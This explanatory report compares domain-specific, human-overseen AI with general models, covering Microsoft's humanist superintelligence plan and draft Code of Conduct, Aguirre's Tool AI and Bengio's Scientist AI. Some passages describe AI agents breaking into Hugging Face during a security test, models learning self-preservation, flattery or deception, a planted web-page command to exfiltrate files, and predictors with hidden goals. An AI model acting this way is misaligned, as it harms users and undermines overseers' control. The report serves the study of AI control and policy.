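# Will AI companies turn to domain-specific systems under human oversight, or keep building general capability?

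## The two strategies and the choices inside them

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies mostly build general-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and can write, program, analyse documents and do many other tasks. They also let these models act with growing independence. An alternative strategy is to build domain-specific systems, each of which works in a single field such as medical diagnosis, and to keep people in control of them. Microsoft has said it will take this course, and some researchers and campaigners want the whole industry to do something similar.

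As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the industry. Their newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models are frontier models, the term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind. They make the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Microsoft trains models too, but its best-known medical system runs on models from OpenAI and other developers.

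### How developers make a general-purpose model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful content. They then pre-train the model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

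The training exercise for a language model can be as simple as filling in missing words. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why this produces such a wide range of abilities. To fill in missing words in arbitrary sentences, a network has to form an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks it was never trained to do.

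Pre-training produces a base model, which the developer refines in post-training. One method is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to adapt it to a particular task, field or customer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on a large set of radiology images. Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. During 2025, a growing share of the improvement in general-purpose models came from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

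Last, the developer connects the model to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and filters. With more software, a model can become an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. So a developer determines most of a model's breadth during training, but can still decide afterwards how freely the product acts.

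### How AlphaFold differs

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version, which uses the protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, where they exist, the known structures of similar ones. It predicts a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

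The team trained the network on a public archive of structures that laboratories had determined, and added the network's most confident predictions for about 350,000 more sequences. They also designed the network to keep a record for each pair of amino acids and update these records in triangles, because the distances between any three points have to be consistent. The main training run took about a week on 128 processor cores, and fine-tuning took four more days. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry.

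None of this machinery would help anyone draft a contract, but the line between domain-specific and general systems is less sharp than that suggests. AlphaFold was trained partly to restore hidden parts of protein sequences, a method borrowed from language models. Bengio and colleagues class the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many biological tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind. AlphaFold 3 is still very narrow compared with the full range of things people use AI for.

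### Breadth, autonomy and pace

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls the company's goal "humanist superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, but Microsoft also uses the word for AI that does so in only one field. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wants systems that stay subordinate to people, "optimized for specific domains, with real restrictions on autonomy". That phrase combines two choices that a company can make separately: a system's breadth (the range of tasks it can do) and its autonomy (how much it does without a person approving each step).

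Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show the difference with a worked example. They imagine asking an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They keep the model, tools and request fixed, so the agent is equally capable throughout, and vary only the user's role. An "operator" plans the research and has the agent suggest search terms or summarise a page on demand. A "collaborator" edits the agent's plan and divides the work with it. A "consultant" gives preferences and feedback when asked, while the agent plans and carries out the project over a long stretch. An "approver" and an "observer" have still less to do. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, and that a developer could require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

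A narrow system is not necessarily closely supervised. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and, separately, on generality, their word for breadth. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chat assistant, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. The car can do far fewer things than the chat assistant but does them with far less supervision.

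The two scales may move together in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such classifications, describes an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as general capability grows. This is compatible with Feng's argument if capability limits how much autonomy is useful and developers choose a level below that limit. Commercial pressure could still push them up to it.

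Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI system does. Low autonomy helps but is not enough, because a person who approves every step without understanding any of them provides very little oversight. Highly autonomous systems can still have some oversight, as when Waymo remotely monitors cars that mostly drive themselves.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets different limits from Suleyman. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues for "Tool AI", meaning AI that remains a controllable instrument and does not combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Systems with only one of these properties trouble him least. For example, an auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly capable. He would accept systems that combine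 two of the properties if people managed them with great care, and would prohibit systems that combine all three. A broad and very capable model that only answers questions could therefore pass his test, even though it is not domain-specific.

A company's choices about breadth and autonomy don't determine its pace, meaning how fast it builds and releases more capable models. A company could release a stronger general model every few months and still make users approve each action. It could also stop training new models and give its existing one more autonomy. Pace is closely connected to automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train better ones. Bengio and colleagues say such automation could dramatically accelerate progress before 2030. A system that did only AI research would be domain-specific, but it might speed up the development of all other AI systems.

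### Four systems compared

The table places four kinds of system on the three scales. The placements are approximate, and a maker can move a product along the autonomy scale by changing a setting.

| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Very narrow | Low: it returns a prediction, and a scientist decides what to do with it | Its own: major versions in 2018, 2020 and 2024 |
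| Medical system built on general models (Microsoft's MAI-DxO) | One field in use, broad underneath | Moderate: in simulations it chooses questions and tests before it gives a diagnosis | Tied largely to the general models it runs on |
| Chat assistant (ChatGPT in its basic form) | Broad | Low: it replies, and the user acts | That of the frontier models |
| Coding agent (Devin, Claude Code) | Mostly software in use, broad underneath | High: it plans, writes and runs code over many steps | That of the frontier models |

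The most instructive of the four is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, an "orchestrator" that makes general models act as a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In the system's first published test, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's general model o3 reached 78.6 per cent accuracy without the orchestrator, while MAI-DxO reached 85.5 per cent at a somewhat lower estimated cost in medical tests. Across models from several developers, the orchestrator added 11 percentage points on average. Specialisation produced a real gain, but the general models supplied most of the accuracy.

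A newer version, published by Microsoft in *Science* in October 2026, fits the same pattern. Dmytro Syzov reported in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The cases were simulated, and EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the test did not establish what would happen to patients. Even so, the scores suggest that a company selling a narrow medical product can have a strong interest in rapid progress in the most advanced general models.

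The coding agent works mainly in one domain but is also the most autonomous system in the table, which makes it harder to assume that limiting a system to one field makes it safe.

### Three ways to make a system domain-specific

A developer can train a system for only one field, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. The system then lacks abilities outside that field, and Wang and colleagues point out that using such a model for a new task usually means rebuilding it from scratch. A single-field system is also easier to test, because its task has known right answers. Evaluators can hold some of them back from training and count how often the system gets them right. General models have no single task to test, and their benchmark scores are often a poor guide to how well they do the work people give them.

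A developer can instead adapt a general model to the field. Fine-tuning does this by changing the model's weights, while an orchestrator like Microsoft's adds instructions and software around the model without changing them. Either way, the general abilities largely remain. Wang and colleagues count a fine-tuned general model as general-purpose even when it is used only for one kind of prediction.

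The remaining option is to restrict what people may use a general model for. A bank might offer a chatbot that answers only questions about accounts, with filters on its inputs and outputs and no access to tools it does not need. The underlying model would still have its other abilities, such as writing poetry or code. People disagree about how well such limits hold, particularly for very capable systems.

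A company can adapt or restrict a model without giving up general capability, because both approaches start with a general model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and one such model can support products in medicine, law and customer service at once. A different company can also do the specialising. Wang and colleagues note that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer doesn't need to know what the firm will use it for. Each firm that builds a specialised product this way is another customer for the general model, which gives the developer more reason to train the next one.

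A company pursuing general capability can also train systems for a single field, at least if it is rich. AlphaFold's final training run was tiny compared with a frontier model's, though it followed years of research. Google DeepMind has since broken up the dedicated AlphaFold team, a decision that *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) linked to Google's focus on Gemini. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) gives reasons for caution about what the decision shows. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many staff had moved more than a year earlier, and John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, regarded the original problem as largely solved. Meanwhile, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, announced in February 2026 a purpose-built system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold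 3 on a hard test of how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. Google's parent company has pursued narrow and general AI side by side for years, so starting or ending a specialised product is weak evidence about which strategy a company has chosen.

There are four competing views on where the industry will go. Suleyman argues that companies should specialise and can do so while keeping almost all of AI's benefits. Aguirre argues that companies should build controllable tools but will not keep to that unless something forces them to. Supporters of the leading developers' present course think work on general capability will and should continue. Others expect customers to bring about specialisation, regardless of what the leading companies intend, by buying whatever works best and most cheaply in their own field.

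## Microsoft's case for domain-specific AI, and what it has built since

Suleyman published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on 6 November 2025 to announce the MAI Superintelligence Team, a new group he leads at Microsoft AI (MAI). He had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and spent most of his career making AI more capable. He now wanted the most capable systems to "tend towards the domain specific".

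### The argument of November 2025

Suleyman starts with a system that has learned how to learn, which would probably keep improving until it far outperformed people at every activity. He asks how anyone could contain it (secure and control it) or align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them). He says no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has given him a reassuring answer. His experience doesn't prove that nobody has one, and he invites rebuttals. But his argument holds as long as nobody knows how to control such a system, because a company that built one would then be gambling.

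He then argues that one success would not be enough. A system that keeps changing could be safe one year and dangerous the next, so people would have to contain it for ever. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same, and some people with access to the technology would be malicious or reckless. This is a very demanding standard. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, Microsoft's restraint removes only one possible source.

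Suleyman's alternative is a series of superintelligent systems that each work in one field, which he thinks would be easier to contain and align. He doesn't explain why in any detail, but a diagnostic system that cannot write software, for example, cannot break into a computer, and doctors can compare its diagnoses with what later happens to patients. He wants humanist superintelligence to serve people's interests whatever the state of alignment research. His argument therefore relies on narrowness to keep a system safe enough even if nobody finds out how to make a general one safe.

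Finally, he thinks this approach would deliver almost all of AI's benefits, and he gives three examples. "Medical superintelligence", which he expects within a few years, would diagnose illness at expert level and help plan care in clinics. In energy, AI would help design batteries and materials, run electricity grids and perhaps make fusion work. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable power before 2040. An AI companion would help each person learn, work, organise their life and feel supported.

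Only the medical example fits the argument well. A companion that can teach any school subject and handle its user's affairs needs roughly the breadth of ChatGPT. A collection of narrow tools might be enough for the energy programme, which covers chemistry, engineering and logistics, but Suleyman doesn't show that they would do as well as a general system. Even his working example, MAI-DxO, runs on general models. The essay gives good reasons to think that narrow systems would be useful, but much weaker reasons to think that they would deliver "almost all the benefits". Suleyman's confidence about safety also varies. At one point he says that humanist superintelligence leaves out the "uncontrollable risks" altogether, but near the end he hopes that it can avoid some of them.

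He also admits that Microsoft faces a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party has a reason to defect. Less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely than the kind he wants to build. He therefore calls for the whole industry to change its approach and for companies and governments to coordinate, and he offers his own openness as a start.

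By September 2026 Suleyman had a more specific request. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported him saying that coordination means disclosing to responsible third parties how capable a company's models are. He would not say whether Microsoft was part of a safety pact that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at. He also listed obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, such as finding a neutral party and agreeing on what its staff would do. Microsoft can adopt his strategy alone, but by his own account of the danger, other developers would need to do something similar.

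### The limits on autonomy, self-improvement and goals

Suleyman was blunter about the trade-off in an interview published the same day as the essay, Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025). He called accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission", although he also called himself an accelerationist. He said Microsoft would give up some capability to keep people in control. For example, today's models convert words and images into long lists of numbers that people cannot read, and Suleyman wanted people to be able to control AI in language they understand.

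A news article, *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, drew three rules from the same interview: a humanist superintelligence must not have total autonomy, be able to improve itself, or be able to set its own goals.

None of these rules limits a model's breadth, so a model could master medicine, law and every programming language and still comply. The rule on autonomy is also loose, since an agent that worked alone for a week and then reported to a manager would not have *total* autonomy.

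The rule against self-improvement could matter more. Suleyman fears that AI systems that keep getting smarter would have to be contained forever, and this rule addresses that directly. Its effect depends on what counts as self-improvement, though. It clearly prohibits a model from retraining itself without permission, but it may still allow engineers to use a model to write the code for its successor, which could also make development much faster.

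### What the OpenAI agreement allowed

On 28 October 2025, nine days before the essay, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and relied on its models for many products. According to dig.watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, the new terms let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) independently or with other partners. AGI usually means AI that can match people at all tasks, so Microsoft was now free to build the kind of broad system that Suleyman criticised in the essay.

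*Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible* pointed out that Microsoft could legally use OpenAI's intellectual property to develop its own AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI announced that models built this way would be subject to limits on computing power until someone declared that AGI had arrived, though these limits were well above what developers were then using to train leading models. Microsoft also kept a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI and extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032.

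Under these terms, Microsoft could therefore build a frontier model but did not need to, because it could keep selling products based on OpenAI's models. A company without such a supplier would take a much bigger risk by keeping its own models narrow.

### The models of 2026

In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own, including the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. When Microsoft AI published *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) in September, its website listed five models as its latest. MAI-Transcribe-2 turns speech into text, MAI-Voice-2 produces speech, and MAI-Image-2.6 makes pictures from written prompts or photographs. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash helps programmers and is built into Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Microsoft described the fifth, MAI-Thinking-1, as a model for complex problems, with "competitive reasoning" and top results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of practical software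 work, at a "mid-weight price".

The speech and image models are narrow in that each performs one kind of task, but they are not specialized in a field. A transcription model, for example, may have to handle both court hearings and football matches. OpenAI and Google also make speech and image models alongside their general ones, so these products don't distinguish Microsoft's strategy from theirs. The coding model is closer to being specialized in a field, though Microsoft also calls it "agentic".

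MAI-Thinking-1 is the best test of the essay, and it counts against a literal reading. Microsoft trained three specialist models and then merged them into one general model. If narrowness were the main protection, the obvious choice would have been to keep the three separate and offer each for its own kind of work. One model is simpler to maintain than three, and real problems rarely stay within one speciality, but those reasons for merging apply equally to every other company that builds general models.

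Microsoft's project with the Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit US hospital group, is much closer to what Suleyman described. He most wanted a domain-specific superintelligence in medicine, and a medical model developed with a hospital group has an obvious use and expert users to judge it. The project would support his safety argument more if Microsoft trains the model only for medicine than if it adapts a general model, which would keep its other abilities.

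### The draft Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and invited public comments for six weeks. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027.

The Code came out shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Microsoft had not written it in response to these events. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reported that the company had spent five to six months on it, so work must have begun in about March or April.

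The most detailed English account is *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), by Bas Hennis, who runs a consultancy. Hennis explains that the draft ranks the Code first, then the policies of "operators" (the businesses and people who build products on Microsoft's models), and then users' preferences. A shop that builds a customer-service agent can restrict what customers can ask it for, but it cannot tell the model to ignore the Code.

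Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. An agent that works independently needs an agreed stopping point and cannot continue past it or restart itself without new permission. It should have only the computer access its task needs, and it must tell people about operations with lasting effects before it runs them.

Another rule covers instructions that an agent finds while it works. Under the Code, text from web pages, files, software tools and other AI systems has no authority by default. If an agent is summarising web pages and one contains a hidden command to send the user's files to a stranger, the agent should treat the command as part of the page and not act on it.

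Perhaps the most important rule is that a model must fail a task if completing it would require seriously violating the Code. Reuters linked this rule to the worry that AI can go to dangerous lengths to get something done. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), a Chinese account based partly on the Code, adds that models must not expand their own tasks or adopt goals that people have not given them. This closely matches one of the limits from Suleyman's 2025 interview. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports a ban on models hiding their reasoning. Reuters mentions a duty to communicate in ways that people understand, which turns Suleyman's point about language into a rule.

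Hennis notes that the draft Code covers only the MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. It would therefore not govern the OpenAI models that gave MAI-DxO its best results. Microsoft was also not yet using the Code to train its models, and planned to revise it towards the end of 2026. The draft is good evidence of what the company intends, but almost no evidence of how its current models behave.

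### From breadth to obedience

According to Huxiu, Microsoft rejects in the Code the pursuit of an all-purpose superintelligence that might get round safety constraints, and is willing to sacrifice some generality, autonomy or capability to preserve control. This is weaker than the position in Suleyman's 2025 essay, which presented specialisation as part of the definition of humanist superintelligence. In the Code, Microsoft accepts a limit on generality only if safety turns out to require it, so a company that believed its controls were working could build as broad a model as it liked.

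The table groups the main public commitments by the choice each one limits. The last row comes from an interview Suleyman gave in December 2026.

| Commitment | Breadth | Autonomy and control | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, November 2025 | Systems tend towards particular domains | Systems stay subordinate, with real restrictions on autonomy | Rejects a race to AGI, but wants faster progress on chosen problems |
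| Interview rules, November 2025 | No limit | No total autonomy and no setting of its own goals | No self-improvement |
| Draft Code, September 2026 | Some generality given up if control requires it | No resisting shutdown, widening tasks or hiding reasoning | Pacing left to separate statements by Microsoft's chief executive |
| Suleyman's remark, December 2026 | No limit | No limit | Two or three months behind the leaders |

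Microsoft's emphasis moved from breadth towards control, though less sharply than a comparison of the essay and the Code might suggest, because control was already the main theme of the 2025 interview. A code of conduct also wouldn't normally set out which products to build, so the fact that the Code says little about specialisation doesn't prove that Microsoft has abandoned it. The stronger evidence of the shift is that Microsoft built a general model, MAI-Thinking-1, and then wrote detailed rules in the Code for keeping such models obedient.

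Microsoft's vision of future AI has also become broader. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports the Code's forecast that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within a decade. This sounds much more like the general superintelligence Suleyman had warned about than a collection of domain-specific systems, although such a collection could in principle do the same.

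The day before the Code appeared, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that AI is not worth pursuing unless it helps people and stays under their control. Huxiu reports that he supported both "deliberate pacing" to give safety work time to catch up and independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also wanted AI to spread quickly to more businesses and countries. Microsoft did not announce a pause in its own research.

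Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that on 7 December 2026 Suleyman put Microsoft two or perhaps three months behind the leading developers. Suleyman said the company stayed there "deliberately" because he thought the cost of leading was very high.

The remark concerns Microsoft's position relative to its competitors and implies very little about how broad its models are. It doesn't imply slower development either, because a company that stays three months behind the leaders has to improve its models as fast as they do. At the same event, Suleyman forecast that models would outperform people at many or most digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. He also said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computing power were already "baked into the system".

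### Why Microsoft might have chosen this course

Suleyman's conviction is a reasonable explanation for the emphasis on control. He made containment the central subject of his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, and Albergotti thought his concern was genuine because he had raised it long before ChatGPT made such fears common. Conviction also fits his criticism of Anthropic in December, when he argued that a model which first considers how it feels about a situation would be much harder to control. Conviction is a weaker explanation for the products, because someone firmly convinced that breadth itself was dangerous would have had a strong reason not to merge the three specialists.

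The contract with OpenAI explains the timing of Microsoft's superintelligence team, which the company announced just over a week after it gained the freedom to pursue AGI. The contract also gave Microsoft continuing access to OpenAI's models, which explains how it could show restraint. But these terms don't explain why Microsoft called its goal "humanist" or promised limits that the contract did not require.

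Late entry could account for much of the rest. Microsoft tested its first large language model trained wholly in-house, MAI-1-preview, only in August 2025, years after OpenAI and Google had begun building such models. A company that started so late would be behind whether or not it wanted to be, and the word "deliberately" makes that gap sound better. The website's description of MAI-Thinking-1 as "competitive" and mid-priced fits a capable late entrant and a voluntary delay equally well. If Microsoft had a model that matched the leaders' and chose not to release it, that would distinguish a voluntary delay from the effects of a late start.

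Cost is the best-documented reason, because Suleyman gave it himself. He did not specify in December whether he meant money, danger or both, and Lichtenberg presents the remark as part of his concern for safety. What he told CNBC in April 2025, seven months before the essay, suggests money. He said Microsoft's strategy was to stay three to six months behind the frontier, because building the most advanced models took so much capital and following was cheaper. So Microsoft had chosen to follow before it presented humanist superintelligence as a safety strategy. If his rough figures are comparable, the company also moved closer to the frontier between April 2025 and December 2026, while its public statements about safety grew stronger.

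Microsoft's business customers give it another motive. Albergotti argued that most of them don't want superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that was extremely reliable. Microsoft sells Office and Windows to companies that need software to behave predictably, and unpredictable AI requires expensive human checking. Huxiu made a similar point about banks and hospitals, which want to know what an agent may access, keep a record of what it did and be able to stop it. Nadella also insists that companies should keep control of their own knowledge and choose between models, a position that suits a business selling cloud services and management software.

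This explains the Code particularly well. Stopping points, minimal access and honest records would reassure a safety researcher, but a corporate technology department would ask for them too. Such customers care more about obedience than narrowness, and may be happy with a very general assistant as long as it follows instructions. Microsoft's commitments have moved in the same direction.

All of these explanations are probably partly true. Cost and late entry best explain why Microsoft follows the leaders, while conviction and customer demand best explain its rules on control. None of them gives Microsoft much reason to avoid a general model once it can afford to build one.

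### A general base for specialised products

Microsoft has a good reply to the charge of inconsistency. Suleyman wrote that humanist superintelligence would "tend towards" particular domains and begin with particular social problems, but he did not promise that every model would know only one subject. A medical assistant has to understand a patient's ordinary speech, read a doctor's notes and reason about unfamiliar combinations of facts, all of which a general model does well. Microsoft could build one general base and turn it into separate products for medicine, energy or office work. It has already done this on a small scale by tuning a model for Excel. On this reading, MAI-Thinking-1 is a general base that Microsoft would specialise later.

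The reply succeeds as a defence of the products. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system cares whether it diagnoses accurately, and may not mind that the underlying model can also do unrelated tasks. Other companies build specialised systems the same way, so Microsoft's approach is not unusual.

The original safety argument is harder to defend when focused products are built on a general model. Suleyman expected focused systems to pose milder control problems, and the simplest reason is that they lack dangerous abilities. A general base model still has those abilities, whatever products Microsoft builds on it. The staff who train and test it work with the whole model, and so would anyone who stole it. Microsoft's Code reflects this by applying its rules to the MAI models themselves, including when operators build products on them.

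If Microsoft builds specialised products on a general model, its safety case depends mainly on that model continuing to follow human instructions. In 2025 Suleyman said that nobody knew how to guarantee this for a system that keeps getting smarter. Microsoft can answer that it will not let its models improve themselves, so people will have time to test each version before building the next. That rule would then matter more to the safety case than how many fields the models work in, especially if it also barred using today's models to build their successors.

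## The case that companies should build tools but will not do so unprompted

Suleyman hopes that other companies will follow Microsoft's example. Anthony Aguirre, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who all work outside the large companies, also want AI to stay under human control, but they expect competition to stop companies from following such an example. The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic and expects ordinary engineering to produce limited, useful AI services. All four believe that people can have most of the benefits of AI without building systems that are general, highly capable and autonomous at once.

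### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre uses the initials AGI for a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* he argues that having all three makes people so effective, and he expects the same combination to make AI dangerous. A system that lacks one of them is more limited. AlphaGo can only play Go. A brilliant model that only answers questions could explain how to break into a bank's computers, but somebody else would have to do it. An agent that is general and autonomous but not very clever would probably fail at anything ambitious. A system with all three properties could make a harmful plan, carry it out and adapt when people tried to stop it.

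Systems with two of the properties would still need careful management. The brilliant question-answerer, for example, would not act on its own, but people could misuse it. Aguirre points out that someone with enough money could already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find a team willing to do something so clearly wrong. A capable and obedient tool would take away that obstacle. He wants strict limits on which powerful models developers release for anyone to modify, because users can usually remove the safeguards.

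Control, as Aguirre describes it, requires people to be closely involved in what a system does and to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, it requires the developer to guarantee limits on what the system can do. The developer would have to give a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers in other safety-critical fields already must. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025 engineers could prove such things only for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hoped that AI would help them go further.

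He thinks the world would lose little by stopping there. DeepMind trained AlphaFold with about one hundred-thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and scientists with good tools can do the physics and medicine themselves. In *Keep the Future Human* he accepts that cures would come later and calls this a real loss. But he argues that people can always build AGI once they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. The exceptions are those who would die of a disease that a faster programme might have cured. The case for waiting is strong only if building AGI sooner carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.

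Aguirre is less confident that people could manage the tools. He answers "a clear…maybe", and only for tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Developers have since built much more powerful systems.

### A coding assistant that gains independence

The three properties are easy to apply to AlphaGo but much harder with a product that changes gradually. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on a frontier model. At first it suggests the next line of code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. The next version edits several files and shows the programmer the changes. Then it starts to run tests and fix whatever fails, because waiting for someone to press a button wastes time. Customers let it work through a list of bugs overnight, later let it release routine fixes without review, and eventually let it read users' complaints and decide for itself what to fix.

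The company might use the same model throughout. That model was general and highly capable from the start, so only its low autonomy kept the product out of the category that Aguirre would prohibit. Each new version is slightly more autonomous than the last and worth paying for, so the company can end up with an autonomous general system without ever deciding to build one.

Aguirre's account of control suggests that once the assistant begins to release fixes without review, the company should have to guarantee what the assistant will not do, because people have stopped making an important decision. The company could count past failures, but it would learn little from that count about a rare and very damaging failure, or about how the next model would behave.

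Aguirre admits that pushing one property very hard tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He mentions two possible remedies, which are to train models that plan badly or to build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Neither would suit the coding assistant, because customers pay for its ability to plan and act. Some critics conclude that useful tools will generally turn into agents.

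### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build a system that is general and highly capable but trained to stay passive. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and twelve colleagues warned that the leading companies were concentrating on agents that could do almost anything, and proposed a "Scientist AI" instead. One part would form theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would keep track of uncertainty. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing the idea.

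LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) attributes the danger to how developers train today's models. Pre-training on human writing may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for answers that people approve of may teach it to flatter or deceive. LawZero wants to remove both influences.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with three stages. In the first, software rewrites the training material to separate claims from facts. If a seller writes that a supplement cures baldness, the system learns only that this seller made this claim on a certain date. The system then has to estimate separately whether the supplement works. Measurements, proofs and program outputs can go in as facts. A sentence such as "I don't want to die" becomes evidence about the person who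 wrote it, rather than text for the system to imitate.

In the second stage, developers train a predictor, Q, where Q(y | x) estimates the probability that a statement y is true given background information x. They train Q to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by updating a set of initial assumptions on all the data. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the statements given a probability of 0.7 will be true. For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements. If a chemist asks whether a molecule will damage the liver, this component might propose that the molecule blocks a particular enzyme. Q then estimates the probability of each statement, and the system uses these estimates in its answer.

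In the third stage, ordinary software that people can inspect controls whether the system releases the answer. It uses Q to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is above a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The most important rule that Bengio and his colleagues set is that developers may not use any training signal based on what happens after people use the system's answers. Suppose the system predicts that a bank will fail, customers hear about it and withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result. Rewarding the system for this prediction would teach it that it can become more accurate by changing the world. Developers could record the bank's failure in the data for a later system, but they could not use it to reward the present one.

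Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many false assurances of safety that are consistent with each other, and these are very unlikely to arise by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

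The proof is only as useful as these two expectations, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments, not measurements. C seems the more doubtful. Training favours networks that predict well, and a network that plans internally might predict well. If such networks also tended to develop goals, training could produce dangerous predictors much more often, even though nobody had rewarded harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with a hidden goal would have to give a consistent pattern of wrong answers to achieve it, and that training penalises wrong answers. This reply is good if the wrong answers are frequent enough to be detected in training, but weaker if a few well-chosen ones would achieve the goal. The proof is also not meant for harms that a single mistake could cause.

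They also leave out misuse and the safety of agents that use the predictor. The second omission matters because a programmer could repeatedly ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve some aim and then carry out the answer. Even if the predictor has no goals, the complete system would act as if it had them.

### What LawZero has built and tested

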